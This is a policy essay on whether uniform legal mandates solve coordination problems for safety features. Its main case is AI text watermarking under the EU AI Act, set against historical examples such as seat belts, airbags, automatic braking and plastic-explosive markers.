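# Uniform mandates for AI safety features that no single firm will adopt

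## The argument for making every firm adopt a safety feature

A text watermark is a pattern in the wording of AI-written text that readers cannot see but software can detect. It would let a teacher or editor check whether a chatbot wrote an essay or article. The person who requested the text may not want anyone to check, so a company that watermarks its chatbot's text risks losing customers to competitors that don't. Since every company faces this risk, each has a reason to wait for the others. A common remedy is a law that requires all of them to add the watermark at once. Customers who dislike it then have no unmarked chatbot to switch to, so no company loses them to a competitor by adding it.

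Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act, the marking rule, has required companies that supply generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it. The reasoning behind the rule applies to any safety feature that protects other people more than it pleases the buyer.

### Why firms wait for one another

Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), computer scientists at Case Western Reserve University, wrote in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* that AI companies "face disincentives to move unilaterally". An early adopter may lose users who find the watermark restrictive, for example because it helps platforms moderate content, especially if competitors offer unmarked alternatives. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) described the same conflict. Society gains from marks, but sellers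 often want to offer customers content with no sign of its artificial origin. Both groups of researchers reasoned from incentives and did not measure how many users would leave.

The conflict arises because the people who pay for the chatbot are often not the people who benefit from the watermark. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) distinguishes users who mainly read content, who are likely to welcome watermarks, from users who produce it, some of whom may try to remove a mark that would expose them.

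This is a unilateral-adoption problem, in which a firm loses by adopting a safety feature alone, so no firm adopts it. In an invented example, firms A and B each sell a chatbot and have 100 users each. Ten of each firm's users dislike watermarks enough to switch if their own firm marks its text and the other doesn't. The table shows how many users each firm ends up with.

| | B leaves text unmarked | B marks text |
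|---|---|---|
| **A leaves text unmarked** | A 100, B 100 | A 110, B 90 |
| **A marks text** | A 90, B 110 | A 100, B 100 |

Firm A has ten more users if it leaves its text unmarked, whatever firm B does. The same is true of B, so neither marks its text. Yet if both marked their text, both would keep their 100 users.

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) suggests that society, and in the long term perhaps the industry, would benefit if all companies adopted watermarking. One possible benefit to the industry is cleaner training data, since models can degrade when trained on text generated by other models. If firms prefer universal watermarking to none, their situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best individual choice leaves all of them worse off than cooperation would.

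The case for a mandate is that an agreement between A and B would be fragile here, because either could gain ten users by breaking it. The case is weaker if firms are willing to mark as long as the others do, perhaps because the only firm without a mark would look disreputable. Each firm would then need only some assurance that the others will mark, and a public agreement might be enough.

### What a mandate is

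A uniform mandate is a binding rule that puts the same duty on every supplier to a market. It differs from three other instruments that often appear beside it in policy debates:

- A voluntary pledge is a firm's own promise, which it can abandon when keeping it becomes expensive.
- A technical standard describes how to build or test a feature, and by itself it obliges nobody to have the feature.
- Liability after harm makes a firm compensate people it has injured, so it influences the firm's design choices only through the prospect of lawsuits.

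Real laws mix these approaches. Nemecek and colleagues give the example of the Americans with Disabilities Act, which names no standard for websites, although its implementing rules require conformance to a published set of accessibility guidelines. The EU pairs its mandatory marking rule with the voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the transparency code), which gives firms one way to show that they comply. A firm that does not sign the code must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

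A duty to disclose is also politically attractive. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* notes that lawmakers often regard mandated disclosure as cheap, light-touch regulation. A marking rule leaves a firm free to sell its chatbot and customers free to use it.

### Marks and detectors

A machine-readable mark is a signal in or attached to content that lets software detect that AI made or altered it. The two main kinds are watermarks and provenance metadata. A visible logo in the corner of an image, by contrast, informs human viewers directly.

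A watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, it may be a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels. In text, it relies on the fact that a language model writes one word (or fragment of a word) at a time. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method with the sentence "The weather today was cold and…". Either "overcast" or "grey" could come next, and a random number normally determines which does. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it instead. The sentence reads as well as before, but anyone with the key can check whether a passage's word choices fit it.

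The check is statistical, so it needs a reasonable amount of text. Suppose, in a simplified scheme, that the key favours half of the possible words at each step. Unmarked text will contain favoured words about half of the time. Let marked text contain them 60 per cent of the time. In a passage of *n* words with *k* favoured ones, the distance from chance, measured in standard deviations, is

*z* = (*k* − *n*/2) / (√*n*/2).

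If 12 of 20 words are favoured, *z* is about 0.9, which could easily be luck. The same proportion in a longer text, 600 of 1,000 words, gives a *z* of about 6.3, and luck is no longer a plausible explanation. The method also needs text where more than one word would fit. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one good continuation, so the key can't affect the choice. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) notes that the signal is weak in computer code and short factual answers for this reason.

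Provenance metadata is a cryptographically signed note, attached to a file, that records how the file was made. The signature lets others confirm who issued the note. The most prominent format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) compares metadata with watermarks. Metadata can hold much more information, but a screenshot or a change of file format can remove it. A watermark is more likely to survive such changes. OpenAI uses both on its images.

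A detector is software that checks content for a mark. It can be confused with commercial tools that guess at machine authorship from style, such as frequent use of certain phrases. Those tools work without a key or the AI company's help, so their accuracy depends on how different machine writing is from human writing. A watermark detector tests only for one key, so if it finds nothing, the text may still come from a different company's model. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns users that the text may also come from the right model but be too short or too heavily edited for the pattern to register.

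In *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) expected style-based detection to fail as machine writing came to resemble human writing. Reliable detection would then require the AI company to build its generator to support it, either by adding a watermark or by keeping a private log of everything the generator produces and searching it as a plagiarism checker would. Since only the company can do this, they proposed that the law require a reliable, publicly available detector as a condition of releasing a generator to the public.

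### Who has to do the marking

A model is the trained network that generates the content. A system is the finished product built around a model, with an interface and whatever else people need to use it. ChatGPT is a system that runs on models OpenAI also sells to other businesses. The AI Act's marking rule applies to systems.

The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. If a travel company builds a holiday-planning chatbot on a model it rents from OpenAI and offers it under its own brand, the travel company is the chatbot's provider. A magazine that uses the chatbot to write articles is a deployer, and a reader planning a holiday with it is neither. Because the marking rule applies to providers, it covers many more companies than the handful that train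 large models. Conventus Law's *Taking The EU AI Act To Practice* makes this point to businesses that assume the rule doesn't apply to them.

Knott and colleagues wanted to put the duty only on the relatively few organisations that build the underlying generators, not on those that adapt them, because a small group is easier to supervise. The AI Act instead puts it on the firm whose product customers choose. The drawback is that a text watermark has to be added while the model is generating the text, so the travel company may need its supplier's help to meet its own legal duty.

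### The four premises

With these terms, the argument for a uniform mandate can take the following form.

1. Firms leave the safety feature out because rivals would gain from a firm that adopted it alone.
2. The rule covers every product that users would switch to.
3. Authorities can enforce the rule on everyone it covers.
4. The feature, once universal, does its job.

Therefore, the mandate solves the problem.

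The premise about rivalry explains why a law is needed, and the other three concern whether the law will work. Any of them may be only partly true, and a mandate may still achieve much of its purpose when one is.

Suppose first that rivalry is not what holds firms back. In the example, the ten users who dislike watermarks would complain but stay, so Firm A must have some other reason for leaving its text unmarked. It may fear that its detector will wrongly accuse people of using AI, or it may doubt that the mark works. Nemecek and colleagues add that an openly available detector helps people learn to evade or forge the mark, while a restricted one is costly to run securely. OpenAI built a text watermark years before the marking rule applied and did not release it, and any of these reasons could in principle explain such a decision. A law could still force A to mark its text, but it would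 override A's objection without removing the cause. If the objection is sound, the law spreads a bad feature to every firm. The premise can also fail because customers want the feature and firms adopt it unprompted, in which case the mandate matters only for the firms that lag behind.

Coverage is the extent to which a mandate binds the products users would switch to. A third chatbot, C, might escape the rule because it runs on an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, or because its supplier operates under another country's law. If A and B both obey and each loses its ten reluctant users to C, each is left with 90 users, the same number a lone adopter would have had. The 20 people who moved include those with the strongest reasons to hide their use of AI, so a rule that covers nine-tenths of the market may prevent much less than nine-tenths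 of the deception. How many people move depends on C's quality and convenience. If C is slow or writes badly, most users will tolerate the mark, and complying will do little harm to A and B.

Weak enforcement recreates the original problem among the firms that the law does cover. If B ignores the rule and no authority acts, B has 110 users and A has 90, so A has lost customers by obeying. A fine deters B only if the fine, multiplied by the chance of B being caught, exceeds what the extra users are worth. The authority must also be able to recognise a violation. B could apply a watermark so weak that the first edit removes it, and still claim to comply. Nemecek and colleagues call this symbolic compliance, and they expect it wherever a law demands a "robust" watermark without saying how much editing the mark must survive.

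The last premise is about the public's problem, while the others are mostly about the firms' problem. A mandate could put A and B on an equal footing, and both could obey it without losing customers, but the teacher could still be unable to tell who wrote the essay.

A missing mark becomes informative only when nearly all AI text carries one. Suppose students wrote half the essays in a pile and chatbots wrote the rest, and a detector never finds a mark in a student's work. If it finds a mark in only half of the chatbot essays, an essay without a detected mark still has a one-in-three chance of being a chatbot's. If it finds a mark in 95 per cent of them, the chance falls to about one in twenty. Universal adoption can move a teacher from the first situation towards the second, but only if the marks survive students' changes to the text and the teacher has access to the detectors.

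## Why a firm will not adopt a safety feature alone

In 1969, after the ice hockey player Teddy Green suffered a severe brain injury from a blow with a stick, *Newsweek* asked why professionals still played without helmets. One player said that it was foolish not to wear one, but that he didn't because the others didn't. If the league required helmets, he said, they would all wear them "and nobody would mind". The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) used the story in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* to introduce a study of either-or choices in which each person's result depends on what the others choose. According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players who skated without helmets almost always voted for a helmet rule in secret ballots.

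Many players believed that a helmet would make them less effective, and others feared ridicule. A rule deals with both worries. If helmets slow everyone equally, nobody falls behind, and players can't be judged on their courage for wearing something compulsory. Schelling compared this to baseball, where nobody thinks a batter timid for wearing the helmet the league requires. A law can protect an AI company in a similar way. When Anthropic told customers in August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text, it said that it and several other major providers were doing so to comply with the EU AI Act.

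The first premise of the argument for a mandate is that AI firms are in the same position as these players. But a firm can have other reasons for leaving out a safety feature, and some of them make a mandate unnecessary or unwelcome.

### Three situations that look the same from outside

The table gives invented annual profits, in millions of euros, for one of two identical firms.

| Situation | Both adopt | It adopts alone | It holds out alone | Neither adopts |
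|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 8 | 4 | 11 | 7 |
| Assurance game | 8 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Benefit only to outsiders | 6 | 4 | 9 | 7 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm earns more by not adopting the feature, whatever its rival does (11 instead of 8 if the rival adopts it, 7 instead of 4 if the rival doesn't). So neither firm adopts it and each earns 7, although each would earn 8 if both adopted it. A mandate would raise each firm's profit by 1, so the firms should welcome it. A joint promise would not be enough, because a firm could earn 11 by breaking it while its rival kept it.

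In the assurance game, a firm wants to do whatever its rival does. If the rival adopts, adopting pays 8 and holding out pays 7. If the rival holds out, adopting pays only 4 and holding out pays 6. The firms can get stuck with neither adopting, but once both have adopted, neither gains by going back. A promise can therefore replace a law if each firm believes the other. How strongly must it believe? Let *p* be the chance that the rival keeps its word. Adopting is the better bet when

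8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) > 7*p* + 6(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above two-thirds. Public monitoring can help a promise over that threshold. Schelling drew the same line between improvements that sustain themselves once everyone expects them and improvements that need coercion or an enforceable contract.

When the feature benefits only outsiders, each firm has as much reason to hold out as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the firms gain nothing by adopting together. A mandate cuts each firm's profit from €7 million to €6 million a year, so both will oppose it. It may still be a good law if readers, teachers and everyone else outside the two firms together gain more than the €2 million a year that the firms lose. Schelling noted that cooperation can also help the group and harm the public, as when racketeers solve their own dilemma by enforcing a code of silence.

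Neither firm adopts the feature at first in any of these situations, so their inaction alone doesn't show which situation they are in. Their response to a proposed law is better evidence, although a firm may support a law in public only to look responsible.

The example in the previous section, with two chatbots and 200 users, lies on the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the case where only outsiders benefit. It included only customer numbers, and each firm had 100 customers whether both marked their text or neither did. Once the cost of running the watermark is included, both firms are better off if neither marks its text than if both do, unless universal marking brings them some benefit.

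With more than two firms, a partial agreement may be possible. Schelling used *k* for the size of the smallest group whose members do better by adopting together than if nobody adopted, even while everyone else holds out. If *k* is three in an industry of ten, three firms can benefit from adopting the feature together even if the other seven don't. If *k* is ten, a single refusal can stop the agreement.

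### What going first costs

A firm that adopts a feature alone pays for the feature and also loses the profit it made on every user who leaves. If the feature costs *c* a year, the firm earns a margin of *m* on each user, and *u* users leave, its annual loss is

*c* + *m* × *u*.

An illustrative firm has ten rivals of equal size and a million users, and it earns €20 a year on each user. A watermark would cost it €200,000 a year to run, and 50,000 of its users dislike watermarks enough to switch. If it adopts the watermark alone, it loses €1.2 million a year. If a law required the firm and nine of its ten rivals to adopt it, the benefit to the firm would depend on where those 50,000 users would go.

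| | Users who leave | Lost margin | Cost of the feature | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm adopts alone | 50,000 | €1,000,000 | €200,000 | €1,200,000 |
| Law covers nine of ten rivals, users scatter evenly | 5,000 | €100,000 | €200,000 | €300,000 |
| Law covers nine of ten rivals, users all seek the unmarked one | 50,000 | €1,000,000 | €200,000 | €1,200,000 |

If each user has one particular rival in mind and those preferences are spread equally over the ten, nine-tenths of the users who would have switched stay, because their preferred alternative also has a watermark. The law therefore removes 90 per cent of the loss from switching. The firm still bears the cost of the feature, but so do the covered rivals, so the firms may be able to pass some of it on in their prices.

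If all 50,000 users look for the best chatbot without a watermark, they all go to the one uncovered rival, and the law has not reduced the firm's loss. Ten firms are now losing 50,000 users each, so the rival gains 500,000 users worth €10 million a year, much more than if only one firm had adopted. Schelling described the same effect in whaling, where a crew that ignores a catch limit catches more whales when the other crews observe the limit more strictly.

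Which assumption is more realistic depends on why people leave. People who leave because a chatbot has become slower or more expensive may go to any of several competitors, but people who leave to avoid a watermark have a reason to find out which products lack one. For watermarks, it therefore seems more realistic to assume that people who leave will switch to an unmarked chatbot, provided it is good enough.

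By the same reasoning, a firm with no serious rivals could adopt a safety feature alone. *Watermarking is a No-Go*, a letter in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, makes this point but adds that watermarks would come nowhere near justifying a monopoly. It also expresses doubt that one country's law would help, since providers elsewhere could keep selling unmarked output.

### OpenAI's unreleased watermark

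OpenAI is the best-documented case of a company that built a text watermark and held it back. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the tool had been ready for about a year. A person familiar with the project said that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button" (extract in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*). *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024), a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, reports that employees had argued about the tool for roughly two years, torn between the company's commitment to transparency and its wish to attract and keep users.

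According to internal documents, the watermark was 99.9 per cent effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. Justin Fisher, who commented on the blog post, objected that "enough" might mean far more than a student essay, and that the figure did not show how well the watermark worked after a student had lightly edited the text.

OpenAI had also gathered evidence on how people would react from two surveys in April 2023, according to the *Journal*'s account, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2024). In one, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the other, 69 per cent of ChatGPT users expected cheating detection to produce false accusations, and nearly 30 per cent said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't. Willison concluded that a company adding a watermark would be at a competitive disadvantage and still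 wouldn't stop determined cheats, who could use a different model.

The 30 per cent figure is the most direct evidence for the rivalry premise, because the question was about a company acting alone. But it does not measure lost revenue, since people can use ChatGPT less without leaving it. If the 30 per cent were typical users and each cut their use by a fifth, total use would fall by only about 6 per cent, and subscribers who stayed would still pay the same fee.

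People also don't always do what they say they will. After Green's injury, the hockey player Don Awrey announced that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that viewers of a Boston television channel knew he did not wear one. The error could also go the other way, since a student who relies on ChatGPT to cheat may not admit in a survey that a watermark would make them stop using it.

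The 30 per cent may also include users who dislike watermarks so much that they would use ChatGPT less even if every chatbot had one. Isolating the effect of rivalry would require asking the same users what they would do if all of ChatGPT's rivals marked their text as well. The difference between the two answers is the loss that a mandate could prevent.

OpenAI's public explanation, in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), did not mention losing customers. The company said it had put images, audio and video first because it considered them riskier. Its text watermark was accurate and survived local changes such as paraphrasing, but not changes to the whole text. A user could defeat it by translating the text, having another AI model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleting the characters. OpenAI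 also worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. The detector seldom flagged human writing by mistake, but even a low error rate would produce many false alarms across a huge volume of text.

OpenAI may have held back for these reasons, to keep its users, or both, and either motive might have been enough by itself. TechSpot thought the survey was probably the main reason, but that is an inference. OpenAI's spokesperson said only that the company was taking a "deliberate approach" because of the complexities and the likely effect on the wider ecosystem.

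A mandate would remove only some of these obstacles. Firms would worry less about losing users to a rival that doesn't watermark its text. Rewording text with a second chatbot would also be a less effective way to evade detection, since that chatbot would add its own watermark. The special-character trick would still work, and the stigma would remain. False alarms might become more common. Suppose ten companies each ran a detector that wrongly flagged one human-written text in 1,000. If their errors were independent, a teacher who ran every essay through all ten would wrongly suspect about one honest student in 100.

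OpenAI's actions in 2026 fit this mixture of motives. It added an invisible watermark to its images in May and to supported audio in July, and announced no regional limit for either. Text watermarks came later and only where the law required them. In October, the company said it would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). Businesses that build on its models can choose the watermark anywhere in the world (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*).

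The EU's marking rule changed what OpenAI did in Europe, but not its opinion of text watermarking. *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (OpenAI, 2026) still called text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations. If OpenAI had been waiting only for its European rivals to act, the rule should have ended its reluctance there.

### Google marked its text anyway

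Google is a counterexample to the claim that no firm will adopt a safety feature alone. It announced in May 2024 that its SynthID watermark could mark AI-generated text, and it has watermarked text in the consumer versions of its Gemini chatbot since that year. No law yet required this, and ChatGPT's text had no watermark. Nemecek and colleagues report that Google also compared marked and unmarked answers across nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no difference in users' feedback.

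This rules out the strongest version of the premise, that no firm can afford to go first, but it does not show that going first costs nothing. Google ran the comparison itself and published only overall results. It used a watermark setting that does not change the probability of any single answer, so quality would not be expected to fall. Most importantly, feedback on an answer shows only whether the user liked it, and a student who likes an essay may still leave on learning that the teacher can trace it.

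In 2024 a teacher usually couldn't check text for Gemini's watermark because Google's detector, as Daily Nous noted, was still in beta testing and not widely available. A watermark that almost nobody can check gives users little reason to leave, and many Gemini users may not have known about it. Anthropic's watermark got far more attention in August 2026, and the business press reported that some customers cancelled their subscriptions. The number of customers a firm loses by acting alone may therefore depend less on the watermark than on who can use the detector. If so, a firm can avoid most of those losses by marking its text and keeping the detector to itself, but the public then gets little benefit from the watermark.

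Google's position may also have been unusual because it runs a search engine and could benefit from recognising machine-written pages. A company that sells only a chatbot has less use for that ability.

### The carmakers' braking pledge

Car safety offers a test of the assurance game because nearly a whole industry once promised to adopt a feature together. Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect an imminent crash and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. In March 2016, 20 carmakers with more than 99 per cent of the US market promised to make it standard on virtually all their lighter cars and trucks by September 2022, and on heavier ones three years later. The agreement came from talks with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers.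 Both agreed to publish each company's progress every year. NHTSA expected the pledge to deliver the feature three years sooner than a regulation could, according to IIHS (2016).

Progress was uneven. In the first annual update, only four of the 20 companies told NHTSA that the brakes were standard on more than half of their 2017 models. By August 2020, ten companies had passed the target of 95 per cent of vehicles, while five were still below half, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020). General Motors rose from 73 per cent in 2022 to 98 per cent in 2023, and Porsche from 70 to 96. By then all 20 companies had met the target for lighter vehicles, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

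So almost the whole market reached a common minimum under a pledge with no fines attached. The assurance game predicts this, but other explanations fit at least as well. Audi, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo had met the target by 2019, when many competitors were far behind, so going first evidently did them no great harm. The feature protects the people who buy the car, and carmakers earned credit for it in both NHTSA's safety ratings and the institute's awards. The slowest companies caught up only after November 2021, when Congress ordered NHTSA to make the brakes compulsory. The pledge may have coordinated the companies, or it may have sped up a change that the market and the threat of a law were already causing.

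NHTSA issued its rule in 2024 even though about 90 per cent of new light vehicles built in 2022 already had some form of automatic braking. Congress had required the rule, but the agency also gave its own reasons in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. The main one was that the braking systems carmakers had pledged to install were too weak. A car could satisfy the pledge by slowing by 10 miles per hour in a single test at 12 or 25 miles per hour, but the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen in crashes above 25. The new rule requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour, and to stop for pedestrians in the dark as well as in daylight. NHTSA estimated that this would save at least 362 lives a year.

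NHTSA particularly doubted that the market would supply pedestrian braking, which protects people outside the car. It was not sure that carmakers would adopt this feature as readily as they had adopted braking that protects their customers. Even features that help the driver, such as rear-view cameras and electronic stability control (which helps to prevent skids), had reached only about 70 per cent of vehicles through the ratings programme.

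The carmakers had accepted the pledge, but they fought the rule. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes how their trade association asked NHTSA to reconsider it in June 2024 and went to court in January 2025. The association's president said the rule would make cars more expensive without really improving safety. One would expect the complaint about expense from firms that must pay for a benefit to outsiders.

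However, some of the resistance may have had a sound technical basis. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Its preliminary tests of 2025 models had found that automatic emergency brakes still struggled at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Meanwhile, drivers have had a weaker version of these brakes for years because of a voluntary promise.

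A similar pledge would probably be harder to sustain for text watermarks. Car buyers may be unwilling to pay extra for pedestrian braking, but few would change brands to avoid it. Some chatbot users do want to avoid watermarks, so the first company to break a joint pledge would have customers ready to switch to it.

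## What earlier safety mandates achieved

When buyers dislike a safety feature or refuse to pay for it, governments have often made it compulsory, with very uneven results. Car safety rules have helped save hundreds of thousands of lives, but for ten years no new pistol met the requirements of one handgun rule.

### Seat belts, fitted and worn

Ford's 1956 models gave the American car industry an early reason to think that safety doesn't sell. Ford advertised stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to protect the driver's chest, and it offered lap belts and a padded dashboard as extras. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year, and many in the industry blamed the safety campaign. The evidence was weak, since Chevrolet had also outsold Ford in 1955 and the whole market shrank in 1956. Still, a carmaker that believed the campaign had hurt Ford's sales had good reason not to promote safety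 features before its competitors did.

Wisconsin required lap belts in the front of new cars in 1961, and by 1964 about half the states had similar laws. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), an evaluation for the road safety regulator NHTSA, reports that American carmakers were fitting front lap belts to all their new cars by 1964 or 1965. The federal government followed in January 1968 with a rule requiring belts at every seat.

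The seat belt rule easily satisfied the premises about coverage and enforcement. Every new car had belts, so no carmaker could win customers by leaving them out, and an inspector could check compliance by looking inside the car. But most people got no protection from the belts because they didn't wear them.

| Year | People wearing belts | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 19% | Federal rule in force for eight years |
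| 1982 | 11% | No state yet requires drivers to wear belts |
| 1984 | 14% | New York's law, the first, takes effect in December |
| 1987 | 42% | Laws in 29 states |
| 1994 | 58% | Laws in nearly every state |
| 2012 | 86% | Decades of national campaigns |

The figures up to 1987 come from counts of drivers in a group of cities, and the later ones come from a national survey of front-seat occupants, so the two are not strictly comparable.

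From January 1972, NHTSA required new cars to sound a warning if the people in front had not fastened their lap belts. Belt use stayed low, so from September 1973 the agency required new cars to have either automatic protection, such as airbags, or an ignition interlock, which kept the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Most carmakers chose the interlock. Drivers hated it, but most new cars had one, so they could not avoid it by choosing another brand and complained to Congress instead. In October 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks or even a continuous buzzer, and a warning of four to eight seconds took their place. A uniform mandate protects firms from losing customers to competitors, but it can also lead those customers to oppose the rule together.

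Laws requiring drivers to wear seat belts led to widespread use, which the interlock had not. Kahane estimates that all car safety features together saved about 4,800 lives in 1984 and 11,300 in 1988. Most of the increase came from people starting to wear belts that had been in their cars for years.

### Airbags and the cheapest way to comply

General Motors offered airbags, which protect people without requiring them to do anything, as an option on large Buicks, Cadillacs and Oldsmobiles in the 1974 and 1975 model years. The public bought only 10,281 cars equipped with them, and no company offered airbags on new cars in the 1976 to 1983 model years. Buyers may not have wanted airbags at that price, or dealers may have made little effort to sell them, but either way the poor sales gave rivals no reason to offer airbags too.

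In 1977 the government ordered carmakers to protect front-seat occupants automatically, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year. They could use either airbags or automatic belts, which are attached to the door and need no buckling. NHTSA expected airbags in 60 per cent of new cars. By 1981 the carmakers were planning automatic belts for about 99 per cent, and most of the designs let the owner detach the belt and leave it detached. NHTSA decided that the rule would cost about $1 billion for little benefit, and repealed it.

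The insurer State Farm challenged the repeal in court, and the Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (White, 1983) that it was arbitrary. All nine justices agreed that if detachable belts were the weak option, the logical response was to require airbags instead, which NHTSA had never discussed. Five also thought NHTSA had dismissed detachable belts too quickly. They reasoned that people must fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, while an automatic belt keeps protecting people who do nothing until someone disconnects it.

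Later experience partly vindicated each side. According to a Justice Department brief, the replacement rule phased in automatic protection over four years from September 1986 and again let carmakers choose the method. In the first year, 91 per cent of the cars that complied did so with automatic belts. In 1987 researchers looked at 253 parked cars with three-point automatic belts, which had both a lap and a shoulder strap. Owners had unbuckled the belts in more than 99 per cent of these cars, and from then on used them like ordinary belts. Two-point belts, with only an automatic shoulder strap, were still connected in over 95 per cent of 753 cars, but many people did not fasten the separate lap belt. Kahane found that the two-point version cut deaths by 32 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for an ordinary three-point belt. Carmakers sold 31 million cars with automatic belts before they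 stopped fitting them.

As a side effect, the replacement rule gave carmakers a strong reason to lobby for state belt-use laws, because the rule would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had passed suitable ones by 1989. The states fell short of that target and the rule survived, but the laws they did pass probably saved more people than the automatic belts did.

In 1991 Congress ended carmakers' choice between airbags and automatic belts by requiring airbags for both front seats in all cars built from September 1997, and in light trucks a year later. Two airbags were fitted in 5 per cent of model-year 1992 cars, 90 per cent of 1995 cars and all 1997 cars, a year ahead of the deadline. Competition had once discouraged carmakers from fitting airbags, but buyers had come to prefer them to automatic belts, which gave carmakers a commercial reason to fit them. It is therefore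 hard to say how much of the increase the law caused.

Airbags also did less than their supporters promised. In 1977 NHTSA predicted that they would cut deaths by 40 per cent and save 9,000 lives a year. In 1984 it roughly halved the forecast, with a low estimate of 20 per cent and 4,570 lives. Crash records later showed a reduction of about 12 per cent for drivers. Early airbags inflated forcefully enough to kill a small child sitting close to them. By January 2009 NHTSA had confirmed that they killed 29 infants in rear-facing seats and 162 other children, in crashes at fairly low speed. The agency had relaxed part of its crash test in 1997 so that carmakers could fit gentler airbags, and it later required designs that limit or prevent inflation when a child is in the seat. The benefits far outweighed the harm, but a mandate also spreads any defects in the feature it requires.

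### Counting the lives saved

People who wear belts also tend to drive more carefully, so a simple comparison of death rates would flatter the belt. Kahane's method gets round much of this problem by comparing two people in the same crash. One set of data covers older cars with a driver and a front passenger, at least one of whom died. When neither wore a belt, 18,990 drivers and 20,707 passengers died, a ratio of 0.917. When only the driver wore a lap belt, 177 drivers and 274 passengers died, a ratio of 0.646. By this comparison, the belt reduced the driver's risk of death by

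1 − 0.646/0.917 ≈ 30 per cent.

Kahane applied estimates like this one to the national record of fatal crashes and concluded that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Not all of them can be attributed to mandates, because the total includes lives saved by features that carmakers installed early or without any requirement. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts* (2015) attributes 12,584 lives saved in 2013 to belts and 2,388 to frontal airbags. Another 2,800 people would have survived that year if everyone in a fatal crash had worn a belt.

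These estimates start from crashes that happened, so they miss any extra crashes caused by drivers becoming more reckless in safer cars. Economists call this reaction offsetting behaviour. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* that it had cancelled the whole benefit of the federal standards. He used road deaths from before the standards to project how many there would have been without them, and found that actual deaths were about as high. Car occupants were more likely to survive a crash, but there were more crashes and more pedestrian deaths.

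Later research supports a weaker version of the claim. Offsetting behaviour seems to be real in some settings and to cancel part of a safety gain, but rarely all of it. If belts made drivers careless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should rise as more drivers buckle up. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, a 2003 paper by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, tested this with data from every US state. It found that belt use reduced deaths overall, though by much less than NHTSA had estimated, and found no significant sign of more careless driving. In motor racing, however, Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit reported in 2007 that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, raced more recklessly as their cars became safer, though not by enough to raise injuries.

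### A chemical marker in plastic explosives

In December 1988 a bomb made with plastic explosive destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. Plastic explosives give off very little vapour, so the detectors and dogs of the time had trouble finding them. A manufacturer could have made its product easier to detect by adding a chemical that evaporates more readily. But the chemical would have benefited airline passengers, who don't buy explosives, and a bomber could have looked for another company's untreated product.

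The Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection, adopted in Montreal in March 1991, is an international mandate. Each country that joins must stop its factories from making plastic explosives without one of a short list of chemical markers, and must stop unmarked explosives from crossing its borders. The drafters wanted the treaty to cover countries that made these explosives, so it could take effect only after 35 states had joined, including at least five producers. It took effect in June 1998.

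Existing stocks were a harder problem, because plastic explosives stay usable for many years. The convention gave countries three years to use up, destroy or mark most civilian stocks, and 15 years for military and police stocks. Explosives already built into authorised military devices could stay unmarked. The longer deadline fell in 2013 for the first countries to join, so a thief could have stolen legally held, unmarked explosives more than 24 years after Lockerbie. Countries outside the convention have no duty to mark explosives, but more than 150 states have now joined, which leaves fewer places where a factory can lawfully make unmarked ones.

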